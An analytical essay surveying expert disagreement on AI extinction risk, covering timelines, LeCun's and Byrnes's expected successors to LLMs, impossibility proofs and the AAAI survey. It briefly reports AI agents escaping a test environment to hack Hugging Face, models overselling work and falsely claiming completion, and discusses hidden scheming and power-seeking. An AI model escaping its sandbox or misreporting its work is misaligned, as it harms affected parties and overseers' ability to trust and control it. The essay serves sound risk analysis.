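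In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that his post drew more than 110 million views and that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control.

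Hubinger's figure is a total, but it also sets a minimum for his answer to each separate question. The total risk is the chance that advanced AI arrives multiplied by the average risk if it does, and neither can exceed 100%, so each must be at least as large as the total. If Hubinger has advanced AI in mind, he must give it more than a 10% chance of arriving within ten years and more than a 10% chance of killing everyone if it does. A high total like his therefore rules out both doubt about feasibility and doubt about danger. Either doubt alone can produce a low total, which is why LeCun's unconcern needed a second statement to interpret it.

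But even with a high total, we can't infer Hubinger's view of current methods. He might expect LLMs to become superintelligent, or he might expect them to help researchers find something better. A ten-year forecast makes some use of today's technology likely, but he didn't say which he expects, so the first column of his row is blank.

Hinton and Bengio also have blanks there, though people commonly assume that both trust current methods. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), an interview for the French newspaper *Libération*, Jordan, a machine learning pioneer who thinks Hinton is wrong, summarizes Hinton's reasoning. According to Jordan, Hinton believes that researchers have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce it in silicon. They could then make many copies and combine what the copies learn, which would lead to superintelligence. Jordan finds none of these steps credible.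 If his summary is fair, Hinton broadly trusts neural networks. But Jordan gave the summary in order to dismiss the argument, and it doesn't cover whether LLMs are enough.

Reports of a single expert's view can also differ, as they do for Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction. Axios gives it as 10% to 20%. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that his "independent personal assessment" is above 50%. Neither source gives a date. The word "independent" suggests that the higher figure is Hinton's view before considering other people's opinions, and that the lower one allows for colleagues who disagree. A writer can therefore make Hinton sound more moderate or more extreme by choosing between the figures, though both are high enough to count him among the experts who are worried.

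Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work and joined its board in September 2026, is the only person in the table who stated the danger as a conditional. Axios quotes him as expecting that humanity will permanently lose control of superintelligence if anyone builds it "without more robust alignment", in which case most people could die. This makes r1 and r2 high if alignment research makes no further progress, but someone who expected that research to succeed could accept his statement and still give a low total. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Axios in 2025 that there is a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", by which he may have meant extinction or something much milder.

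*AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, is the best-known example of trust in current methods combined with worry about AI risk. In it, AI agents take over the research at a leading company, and superintelligence follows soon after. The scenario describes events that might happen without giving its writers' probabilities for them. One of the writers, Scott Alexander, thinks AGI will probably use deep learning, a much wider range of methods than LLMs alone.

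Some heads of laboratories fit neither camp in the usual debate about LLMs. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now has his own company, say that breakthroughs are still needed, and they also take the risk seriously. Hassabis nonetheless forecast in March 2025 that AI would match humans at any task within five to ten years, so he evidently expects the need for breakthroughs to cause only a fairly short delay. On the first question, he would side with LeCun if "current methods" meant only the methods used today, and with LeCun's opponents if it included whatever his laboratory discovers next.

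That leaves the people who, like the invented person C, trust current methods and aren't worried. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are the usual examples, because they argued in 2023 that AI will be comparatively easy to control. Their argument bears on the third question, but it predates the models that reason at length and the agents that now do much of the work in software. A fair entry for either of them would need a newer statement about the danger and a separate one about methods.

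### Experts who reject the questions

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Kapoor don't fit well in the table because they think the usual debate starts from the wrong picture of AI. They object that optimists and pessimists alike treat it as something like a separate species that acts on its own and may become superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets out their alternative. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they are not predicting that AI will have little effect.

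Narayanan and Kapoor's view doesn't depend on LLMs disappointing people. When GPT-5 came out in 2025 and many users found it underwhelming, some readers took this as support for that view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned these readers that they might not have understood the thesis. The guide also explains why it is hard to find a middle ground between the thesis and *AI 2027*. If the argument had been about how fast models improve, anyone could find a middle ground by picking a rate between the two.

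The formula treats the arrival of advanced AI as an event with a date. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay *AGI is not a milestone*, dispute that any such event will matter in the way people imagine. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) told researchers that no company's laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects the jobs of the future to be radically different. His view is hard to express as values of p and q because advanced AI, like electricity, may have no single date of arrival.

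Narayanan did, however, say that his view is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself repeatedly, and that people should take this possibility seriously. Because his view depends on this, someone comparing him with Hubinger could ask how likely he thinks such a discontinuity is by a given date, and how dangerous he thinks the resulting systems would be. His answers to both might be low, but the word "normal" doesn't establish that.

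In a chapter written in about 2025, the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, argues that companies use the promise of AGI to attract investment and make their plans look inevitable. It says this gives governments an excuse not to deal with the harms of existing systems. It compares this to the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the US government spent a billion dollars pursuing a similar promise and got little for the money.

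The institute says fears of extinction help the companies too, because they make flawed products look all-powerful, encourage the idea of a race against China, and reduce policy to a choice between speeding up and slowing down. It compares this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws more attention to it.

Advanced AI could still be dangerous even if all of this is true. We can't tell whether a warning is true from the fact that it helps a company raise money or that the company's staff believe it. The institute does take a side on methods, citing a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. It doesn't estimate what advanced AI would do if another approach produced it, so the last cell of its row is blank.

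The institute does have an answer to people who say the danger would remain even if LLMs failed. It complains that promoters of AGI excuse the lasting defects of LLMs by defining AGI as a wholly new paradigm that will overcome them. This is a fair criticism of a company that uses the promise of future models to sell current ones. It has much less force against Byrnes, who also expects a new paradigm but has nothing to sell and wishes it would come later. To answer him, the institute would have to argue that the new paradigm is far away or would be harmless.

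Jordan objects to the vocabulary and warned as early as 2019 that the term "artificial intelligence" would cause trouble. Cerf also records him calling the companies' appeals for a slowdown "theater". When his interviewer suggested that he finds the idea of superintelligence absurd, he corrected this to "a science-fiction term". That correction is a reason not to classify him as thinking that no method will ever work. He thinks the subject is harmful for public debate to dwell on, and a person could hold that opinion while giving superintelligence any probability except a large one.

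### What a single label hides

LeCun, Marcus, Jordan and the AI Now Institute are all considered skeptics, but they disagree about whether frightening the public helps AI companies. Forlini reports that LeCun calls the warnings from Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman the worst marketing campaign imaginable. The institute thinks such fears attract customers, and Marcus thinks they attract investors. Jordan suspects they will give the companies an excuse when they miss their financial targets. A reporter who asked one of the four for "the skeptics' view" of the companies' motives would get a different answer from the one another would give.

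The label "AI skeptic" is no better a guide to what they want governments to do. In Seoul, LeCun argued against slowing AI development and said that, with proper safety standards, it is safer than building jet aircraft. Marcus wants legal liability, audits and international treaties.

The label "skeptic" can also affect what people are willing to say. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, describes policy discussions in which people who raise doubts about AGI first apologise for sounding like skeptics and insist that they are not. He writes that this seems to gain them credibility. If he is right, some people who doubt current methods will deny being skeptics when asked, and a count of self-described skeptics will be too low. Salvaggio accepts the label himself, but he still sees risks from AI. The greatest, in his view, is that people will trust brittle systems with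 decisions the systems can't handle, and he thinks talk of approaching AGI makes this more likely. He also complains that discussions of risk assume all AI systems are LLMs. Byrnes has made almost the same complaint, although he fears what Salvaggio finds implausible.

"Doomer" covers just as much variety. Coxon left his job over the danger, Hubinger has kept his, and Christiano has just joined the board of a company that is trying to build the technology. News that LLMs had stopped improving would relieve anyone whose fear rests on a ten-year forecast from today's systems, but it would not surprise Byrnes. Critics who assume the whole group believes in LLMs would wrongly think that such news refutes all of them.

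People on opposite sides may even agree about what went wrong in a particular case. In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what they were asked to do and that their enclosures were badly designed. Jordan also blamed bad engineering. LeCun added that many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher had said much the same that week, and called it one of the main reasons AI might do great harm. LeCun concludes that such incidents are preventable, while the researcher sees cause for alarm. They disagree about whether the companies will fix the problem in time, which is a question about people and institutions more than about AI.

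Sorting experts by their answers to a single question can also distort an argument that depends on the sorting. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that two of the three Turing laureates, Hinton and Bengio, are outspoken about the dangers of superintelligence, while the third, LeCun, is dismissive. It infers that the field is immature, because experts in a mature field would not disagree so much about how a machine operates. The three do disagree about the danger, and the inference may be sound, but they may not have the same machine in mind. LeCun expects advanced AI to come from a design he is still trying to build, so he could disagree with the other two about what it will be like without disagreeing with them about how existing machines work.

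## Testing whether doubt about current methods lowers the risk

LeCun and Byrnes both expect LLMs to fall short of advanced AI, but they disagree about the danger largely because they expect different successors. Each relies on a linking premise, a claim about the successor that connects doubt about LLMs to a view of the risk. Five such premises appear in the debate: that the successor is a long way off, that it will be safer than an LLM, that it will be more dangerous, that it will differ too much for evidence from LLMs to apply, and that advanced AI is impossible.

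### A long delay

People who dismiss the risk because they expect LLMs to stall usually assume that a successor is decades away. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander uses Lindy's Law to argue that one may arrive sooner. He estimates a one-in-four chance of an advance as large as the transformer within three years, and the same chance of one as large as deep learning within about five. People who expect LLMs alone to reach AGI give similar dates.

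His figures follow from the assumption that we are looking at the transformer at a random moment in its time as the dominant paradigm. If it will dominate for *T* years, of which *a* have passed, the fraction a/T is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The transformer will dominate for at least another *t* years if T is at least a + t, which means that a/T is at most a/(a + t). The chance of that is also a/(a + t). It equals one half when t = a, so the median wait for a successor is as long as the paradigm's age. The chance that a successor has arrived after t years is t/(a + t), which reaches one quarter when t = a/3. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait is nine years, and the chance that a successor has arrived reaches one quarter after three years.

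The same formula gives a one-in-four chance that the wait exceeds twenty-seven years and a one-in-ten chance that it exceeds eighty-one. A skeptic could quote those figures as fairly as Alexander quotes three years. It's also doubtful that 2026 is a random moment. People are asking about successors because LLMs have attracted so much money and because some researchers think they can see the limits. It isn't clear whether that puts us early or late in the transformer's period of dominance.

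Alexander's own list of discoveries suggests odds lower than 25%. It includes two advances at least as large as the transformer in the fifty-nine years since 1967: deep learning and the transformer itself. If such advances come at random at that average rate, the chance of another within three years is about 10%. Counting only from 2010, after deep learning, gives one advance in sixteen years and a chance of about 17%. A 25% chance requires a faster pace. Alexander believes the pace has quickened because the field has grown and AI systems will soon join the search.

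The philosopher Toby Ord doubts the second reason. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says coding may not be what holds research back. Researchers also have to choose experiments, spot the important conceptual problems and invent new architectures, and he says current systems haven't shown they can do these things. This objection gets weaker each time an AI system solves a conceptual problem by itself, so anyone who relies on it has to keep checking whether it still holds.

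The date also depends on assuming that a single advance will be enough and that a new method can be scaled up quickly. Alexander makes the first assumption for the sake of argument, and many doubters would reject it. On the second, five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander says most of that time was spent scaling up, and companies already have the computing power. That is plausible for a method that runs well on the same chips and can use the same data, but one that learns mainly from robots or video might first need several years of collecting data and building equipment.

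The table changes these assumptions one at a time. Its last row applies the nine-year formula to each advance separately and treats the two waits as independent.

| What advanced AI needs | Within 3 years | Within 9 years | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advance as large as the transformer | 25% | 50% | 73% |
| The same, at the average rate since 1967 | 10% | 26% | 56% |
| The same, by Lindy's Law, plus five years of scaling up | 0% | 31% | 68% |
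| An advance as large as deep learning | 16% | 36% | 60% |
| Two advances as large as the transformer, one after the other | 4% | 18% | 45% |

Alexander's three-year figure is very sensitive to the assumptions, while the figures for 2050 stay near or above one half. A person who thinks LLMs will stall therefore has a good reason to doubt forecasts of advanced AI by 2029. But to dismiss the possibility before 2050, they would have to believe that several large advances are missing, or one as large as neural networks themselves.

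Alexander's estimate of how quickly companies could replace LLMs is open to a stronger objection. He says that companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs still improve with scale, and that if scaling fails there will be "a few months of confusion" while they try out proposals they already have. If he is right that companies are holding back, most of them haven't begun to search in earnest, and the wait for a successor starts only when LLMs stall. He gives no example of a field that replaced a stalled method within months. A stall might also scare off investors, leaving less money for the search.

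Someone once pointed out to Byrnes that AI winters, long slumps in funding and progress, had lasted as long as thirty years, and that there was no guarantee against another. Byrnes agreed that there was no guarantee but called this "the wrong threshold". To justify ignoring advanced AI, a person needs to be nearly sure that progress will stall for a long time, not just show that it might.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (April 2025) that the timelines people consider long have become much shorter. She describes an older debate between people who thought advanced AI might arrive within ten or twenty years and people who saw no evidence that it would come within thirty. The first group wanted to start preparing at once, since preparation could take decades. The second thought this would waste effort that should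 go to bias, surveillance and poor working conditions. Toner recalls that a 2016 post took 8,500 words to defend the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

Someone who forecasts human-level AI in the 2030s can now pass for a skeptic, though the subtitle of Toner's essay calls that prospect "jarring". Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as a good example of someone with long timelines today. His median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045, which was twenty years away when he gave it. Ten years earlier, a twenty-year forecast would have put him among the people calling for preparation.

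A reader of Toner's essay objected that this describes only the people Toner knows. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon do their jobs, and they laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". The reader allowed that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but thought that people in technology might know just as little about physics. One room of physicists is weak evidence about expert opinion, and they were answering a question about their own jobs. But their answer is a reason not to assume that every doubter of LLMs now expects a successor in the 2030s or 2040s. Some still don't expect one in their lifetimes, and on their view the delay would make the risk over the next few decades small.

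A delay can also make advanced AI safer. One person who replied to *Broad Timelines* argued that most people should concentrate on short timelines, partly because AI is riskier if it arrives soon. If so, learning that LLMs will stall is good news even for someone who is sure that a successor will follow. But most of the benefit depends on what people do with the extra time. Toner would use it to learn how to measure, understand and control AI systems, and to give governments the technical staff to deal with them. Someone who sees the delay as a reason to skip this work therefore can't assume that the delay will make AI much safer.

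### A safer successor

LeCun's case doesn't depend on a long delay, since he is trying to build the successor to LLMs himself. He argues that this successor will be easier to control. An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the ones before. Its good behaviour comes from training, and an unusual prompt can still make it behave badly.

His alternative, which he calls objective-driven AI, would use a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions. Before acting, the machine would search for the plan whose predicted results score best on a set of objectives. Some objectives would describe the task, and others would be guardrails that the engineers write in and the machine can't change. A kitchen robot might have a guardrail against moving a knife quickly near a person. The scoring draws on energy-based models, which *Learning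 Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists among his long-standing interests. Such a model gives lower numbers to things that fit together better, so the machine can choose the plan with the lowest number.

If this worked, the guardrails would apply to every plan, including plans for situations nobody anticipated during training, and a clever prompt couldn't override them. The design would also remove part of the difficulty Carlsmith saw in objectives that engineers can't directly control. This is an argument for a low conditional risk, and it concerns advanced AI, unlike the remark that present systems are too stupid to take over.

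But the knife rule is easy to write because a robot can measure speed and distance. A rule against harming people is harder because no sensor measures harm. The machine would need a component that has learned to estimate it, and the estimates would sometimes be wrong. A planner that compares thousands of plans and picks the one with the best score will tend to pick plans whose harm it has underestimated. A better planner searches more widely, so it finds more of these plans. The guardrails also apply only to results that the machine predicts, so they can't stop unexpected harm.

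LeCun's machine is also closer than a chatbot to the system that people worried about before chatbots existed, one that searches for ways to achieve its objectives. His argument that engineers needn't build in a drive for power is less convincing for such a planner than for a text predictor, because the planner could find that gaining power would help.

A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post about one of his talks, spent several weeks looking for a way to make such a machine safe. The commenter considered training it on the outputs of an LLM playing a model citizen, but reported finding "nothing particularly convincing". A few weeks of work by one person can't show that the problem is insoluble. Readers of the post also noticed that LeCun says there is no such thing as AGI while describing a machine that would meet most people's definition of it. He still has to answer questions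 about whether that machine would be safe.

Even a design with sound guardrails would lower the total risk only if everyone who built advanced AI kept them, and an engineer who can add a guardrail to a list of objectives can also remove it. LeCun's proposal is a reasonable research programme, but until someone builds the machine, any estimate of its safety depends on an untested plan.

### A more dangerous successor

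Byrnes also expects a machine that learns a model of the world and plans with it, a reinforcement learner that works roughly as the brain does, and he thinks it would be much more dangerous than an LLM. An LLM gets most of its abilities by imitating text that people wrote, and it picks up a good deal of how people normally treat one another. The brain-like machine would learn from experience instead, and its goals would depend on its reward function, the code that defines which results count as good. The human equivalent includes compassion and a wish for other people's approval, which nobody knows how to write as code. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* and its sequel that without these the machine would by default pursue its goals ruthlessly.

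Byrnes lists three arguments that people give for expecting ruthless AI, and considers all of them "directionally valid". The first, which he calls external competition, is roughly that ruthless AIs might defeat gentler ones. The second, internal competition, is that ruthless motives within a single AI might defeat its gentler motives. The third, training, is that training might reward whatever gets results. None of these arguments depends on the AI having a brain-like design, so they also give some reason to worry about LLMs as developers train them harder with reinforcement learning.

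The other half of his argument is about speed. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the small human genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that the main learning algorithm is fairly simple and that someone could discover it quite suddenly. A machine that ran it could teach itself each new skill, whereas the makers of LLMs have to gather data or build training exercises for many skills. *Foom & Doom 1* describes a small team whose system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in a very short time, so governments that wait for a visible warning before acting would get very little.

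Byrnes admits that breakthroughs this sudden are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, because someone usually finds a partial version first. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. This is a strong objection because a partial version of the brain's algorithm would probably be useful, and hundreds of companies would notice. Engineers have built several rivals to the transformer, such as Mamba and RWKV, which roughly match it without clearly beating it. This may mean that design no longer matters much and most gains come from scale. Byrnes could reply that all these designs share a limitation, as he would expect if they belong to the same wrong family.

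A brain-like successor could also turn out well. If engineers can copy the brain's way of learning, they may be able to copy its social instincts too and produce an AI as kind as the kindest people. Byrnes works on how the brain produces these instincts. He is pessimistic because he expects researchers to discover the learning algorithm before they work out the instincts.

For anyone who accepts his argument, doubt about LLMs raises the estimated total risk. Suppose advanced AI descended from LLMs has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a brain-like successor has a 40% chance. Suppose also that if LLMs fail, the successor has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Lowering the probability that LLMs succeed from 70% to 10% then raises the total risk from 9.5% to 18.5%.

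### Evidence that may not carry over

In a more recent conversation, *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, the interviewer had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and was surprised by how capable it had become while remaining friendly and willing to accept correction. The interviewer wanted to know how this should change an estimate of the risk. If Byrnes is right about where an LLM's friendly, correctable behavior comes from, it should change the estimate for LLMs but hardly change the one for a brain-like learner.

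*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a post from December 2023, makes a general argument of this kind. It traces the fear of extinction to the observation that people plan far ahead, deceive one another and fight bitterly over small differences in values, and that a machine could do all this better. Research on LLMs had found no sign of hidden planning, and many people took this as a refutation of this fear. The post takes it as evidence that LLMs lack something people have and therefore won't become AGI. It argues that engineers could make LLMs a thousand times larger without risking extinction, but that these models wouldn't found new fields of science either.

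On this view, the same missing ability makes LLMs both safe and limited, so adding it would remove the safety along with the limit. The writer imagines an engineer who correctly concludes that LLMs are harmless and keeps improving them, until a small design change produces a different kind of system. The engineer still thinks of it as a slightly modified LLM, so nobody checks it for scheming.

The prediction that LLMs would stay at a harmless level of capability has held up poorly. LLM agents have since become capable enough to do much of the work in software and to hack Hugging Face. This fits the idea that danger grows with capability.

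Commenters had already criticized the second idea. One gave about a 15% chance that AI could automate research and development while being unable to do complicated planning within a single pass through the network, the computation that yields one token. Such an AI would have to do that planning in written notes, which people could read. Another commenter thought the chance was much higher, because the designs that are cheapest to train can do only limited reasoning in one pass. If AI did turn out this way, most stories about secret scheming wouldn't apply, and studying LLMs would tell us a lot about the systems that matter. A third agreed that readable reasoning would help greatly but saw no sign that developers were on track to keep it honest. The post's writer conceded that a taste for clickbait might have influenced the title, but stood by most of the argument.

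The argument also applies to frightening evidence. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, reports that AI systems often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. If we can learn almost nothing from LLMs about their successor, these findings shouldn't make anyone more afraid of it. People tend to apply the argument only to evidence they dislike. A skeptic who says that LLMs are nothing like real intelligence can't cite their good behaviour to show that advanced AI will be safe, and for the same reason Byrnes can't get much support from experiments in which chatbots misbehave.

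A blanket rule is too crude because only some findings depend on how LLMs work. A chatbot's friendliness probably comes in large part from imitating people, so a machine that doesn't learn by imitation would lack it. According to Redwood, the overselling is worst on long and difficult tasks. A likely explanation is that training rewards work that looks good to whoever scores it, and scorers miss more when the work is hard to check. Training any machine on scores would have the same effect, whatever its design. So if the successor is a reinforcement learner of the kind Byrnes expects, the worrying evidence applies to it better than the comforting evidence does. If it is an LLM with some additions, both apply fairly well.

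### Impossibility

If LLMs were going to fail because no machine could succeed, the risk from advanced AI would vanish. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and other cognitive and computer scientists published what they presented as a proof of something close to that impossibility. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by training it on examples, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it. The data are free of errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, "present or future".

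In the problem the paper calls AI-by-Learning, Ingenia has to find a program, no larger than some fixed size, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance. If people might do either of two things in a situation where eight are possible, a program that picks at random will be right 25% of the time, and Ingenia's has to do a little better. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, but must have a reasonable chance of finding such a program. The margin over chance may shrink as the description of a situation gets longer, but no faster than 1/nᵈ, where *n* is the description's length and *d* is a fixed number.

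The proof compares it with another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, in which a source produces strings of n zeros and ones and labels each string 0 or 1. Either some small, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no small program does noticeably better than chance, and the task is to tell which. A 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that this is intractable, meaning that the work needed soon becomes astronomical as n grows. Suppose Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Anyone could feed it the labelled strings and test the program it found on new ones. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold, and if repeated attempts all failed, the second would. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which Hirahara's result rules out, so Ingenia's method can't exist.

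Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They describe existing systems as "decoys" that look human only until someone tests them properly.

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found a gap in the proof, which he explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). Ingenia's method only has to learn from data about human behaviour, but the proof requires it to learn from any data that a fast program could generate, including data unrelated to people. A method might be excellent at learning human behaviour but useless at Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there is no contradiction. The proof does show that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

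He illustrates the problem with labelled photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of images. Applied to these, the same proof would show that no machine can learn to recognize them, but neural networks have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Learning succeeds in such cases because the data have structure, as human behaviour does, and because engineers choose a learning method whose built-in assumptions suit that structure.

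Van Rooij and colleagues consider it somewhat important that a fast program can generate the data, because this requirement rules out the most extreme cases. Guerzhoy answers that it still allows a great deal that no person would ever do. A better repair would look for unlearnable data within human behaviour, such as data from someone who works out a secret code by hand. But people usually do this on paper, and learning becomes easier if the data include the steps. Guerzhoy's objection is enough to defeat the proof, but he doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is achievable, and that question remains open.

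Even if someone repaired the proof, it would apply only to learning from examples of human behaviour. The paper grants that human thought is a form of computation, so it accepts that a program which behaves like a person exists, and argues only that Ingenia can't find it from such examples. Someone who worked out the brain's learning algorithm from neuroscience, as Byrnes expects, would be using information that Ingenia doesn't have. Advanced AI also doesn't need to behave like a person. A chess program beats every human player with moves that people often wouldn't choose, and a machine could be better than people at research or strategy in the same way.

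The theorem would therefore support doubt about LLMs and any other method that copies what people do, but it wouldn't show that advanced AI is impossible. Some readers have understandably thought it does, because the paper's abstract says that human-level systems in general are intractable to create.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), by a philosopher and an AI researcher, does argue for the wider claim. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human intelligence comes from complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture, whether or not it runs on a computer. They reject the reply that a computer can simulate any physical process, which is known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. They also stress that people live in non-ergodic environments, where, roughly, the past isn't a representative sample of the future. A skeptic can't comfortably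 cite this work alongside the Ingenia Theorem, because van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking is computation, while Landgrebe and Smith deny that any computer model can reproduce it.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that AI's rising test scores are misleading, because test questions leak into the training data and companies tune their systems to the tests. If this argument is correct, LLMs are weaker than they appear, but it has no bearing on whether some other machine could succeed.

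Their main argument, if it were sound, would be a reason to doubt that advanced AI is feasible. But people also face a future that doesn't resemble the past, and they manage without an accurate model of it. A machine would only have to manage as well as people do, so the argument is incomplete without a reason why a machine couldn't. Even a reader who finds the argument persuasive should allow for a mistake in it. Someone who is 90% sure that advanced AI is impossible, and who would otherwise put the total risk at 17%, should still put it at 1.7%.

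## Reading what each survey question measures

A survey can turn the opinions of hundreds of experts into one percentage, which people then quote without the question behind it. Anyone who wants to know what such a result implies about risk should check four things:

- Which of the three doubts would lead a person to give this answer?
- What period did the question cover?
- What did the question tell people to assume?
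- Who answered it, and when?

### The survey behind the "dead end" headlines

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report by 24 researchers on the future of their field. For the report, AAAI (2025) also surveyed its wider community and received 475 replies. In the most quoted result, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

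Anyone who doubts current methods would give that answer, but so would anyone who doubts that advanced AI is feasible at all. Demis Hassabis could have answered "unlikely" because he thinks breakthroughs are still needed, although he doesn't expect them to take long. LeCun could have given the same answer, as could Landgrebe and Smith, who think no computer will ever reach AGI. All of them would give a low p in the formula, but their values of q would range from high to almost zero. The figure also isn't tied to a date, and it doesn't measure what respondents thought AGI would do.

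It isn't clear what respondents counted as a current approach. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% of the survey's respondents considered neural networks alone insufficient for AGI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 8% of them thought neural networks would not be enough but did not call scaling current approaches unlikely to work. They may have counted systems that combine neural networks with other techniques as current. About 62% of those who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. This is a much deeper doubt than thinking that LLMs need one more improvement.

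Two-thirds of the respondents gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. The report points out that academics do not develop the leading models, so many respondents may not have known what the companies were testing. But they probably also had a smaller financial stake in the answer.

It's also unlikely that all 475 people answered the AGI questions, because AAAI let them choose their topics. Just over 55% took the questions on reasoning, and 31% took those on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in an environment). Most of the percentages in the chapter on ethics and safety are multiples of 1/160, which suggests that about 160 people answered those questions. If as many answered the AGI questions, the 76% is about 120 people. They may also have held stronger opinions about AGI than those who skipped the topic.

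The survey's other questions about AGI are more closely related to danger but don't measure it. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77% prioritized AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place, and 82% thought the public should control any AGI that private companies develop.

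People could oppose a pause because they doubt that AGI is dangerous, or because it seems too far away for a pause to matter. RTInsights describes the majority who opposed a pause as including people who thought nobody could enforce one. Support for public control is just as hard to interpret, because people may want governments to restrain an AGI they fear, or may expect AGI to be harmless and very profitable and want everyone to share the profits.

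### How the press reported it

Several outlets narrowed the question to LLMs or made the answer sound more certain. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% thought scaling up LLMs was unlikely to achieve AGI. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* changed "unlikely" to a claim that scaling will not be enough, and applied the 76% to all 475 respondents. Fortune (2025) used the survey to suggest that most academics in the field back LeCun's view of LLMs. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* reported the wording accurately but concluded that scaling is "widely seen as a dead end".

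Narrowing the question to LLMs is a minor error. If scaling up all current approaches is unlikely to produce AGI, so is scaling up LLMs, which are one of them. Readers miss only that many respondents' doubts extended beyond LLMs.

"Dead end" is worse, because a method that falls short by itself can still be a large part of one that works. Marcus expects AGI to combine insights from deep learning with something else, so he could agree with the 76% without thinking that researchers must abandon deep learning. Live Science itself reported that respondents saw pairing reasoning models with other machine learning systems as an exciting path forward. A reader who takes "dead end" literally will think that any successor must start from nothing and is therefore far away, but respondents didn't have to believe this to be counted in the 76%.

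The coverage also made it easy to mistake the survey for reassurance about AI risk. Live Science quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped organize the report, saying that the companies have invested too much in scaling to admit a mistake. Russell also co-chaired the report's chapter on ethics and safety. That chapter sets out the argument that machines more capable than people would very likely pursue objectives that conflict with ours, and that we would be unable to stop them.

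The press also reported that 79% thought public perceptions of AI don't match reality. Many respondents probably meant this as a complaint about hype, since most of those who thought the mismatch was hindering research also said hype drives the direction of research. But Henry Kautz, who chaired the chapter on factual accuracy, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems. He thought perception runs a year or two behind the technology.

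If Kautz is right, some respondents were judging the chatbots of 2023. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so all the answers predate most of the advances of 2025 and everything in 2026. Live Science cited GPT-5's failure to appear as one sign of stagnation, but OpenAI released it later that year. What counts as a current approach has also changed, so the same people might answer differently now. Presenting the 76% as what researchers think today would require a newer survey with the same wording.

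### Asking about outcomes with and without an assumption

A larger survey, run by the research group AI Impacts in late 2023, did include questions about danger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

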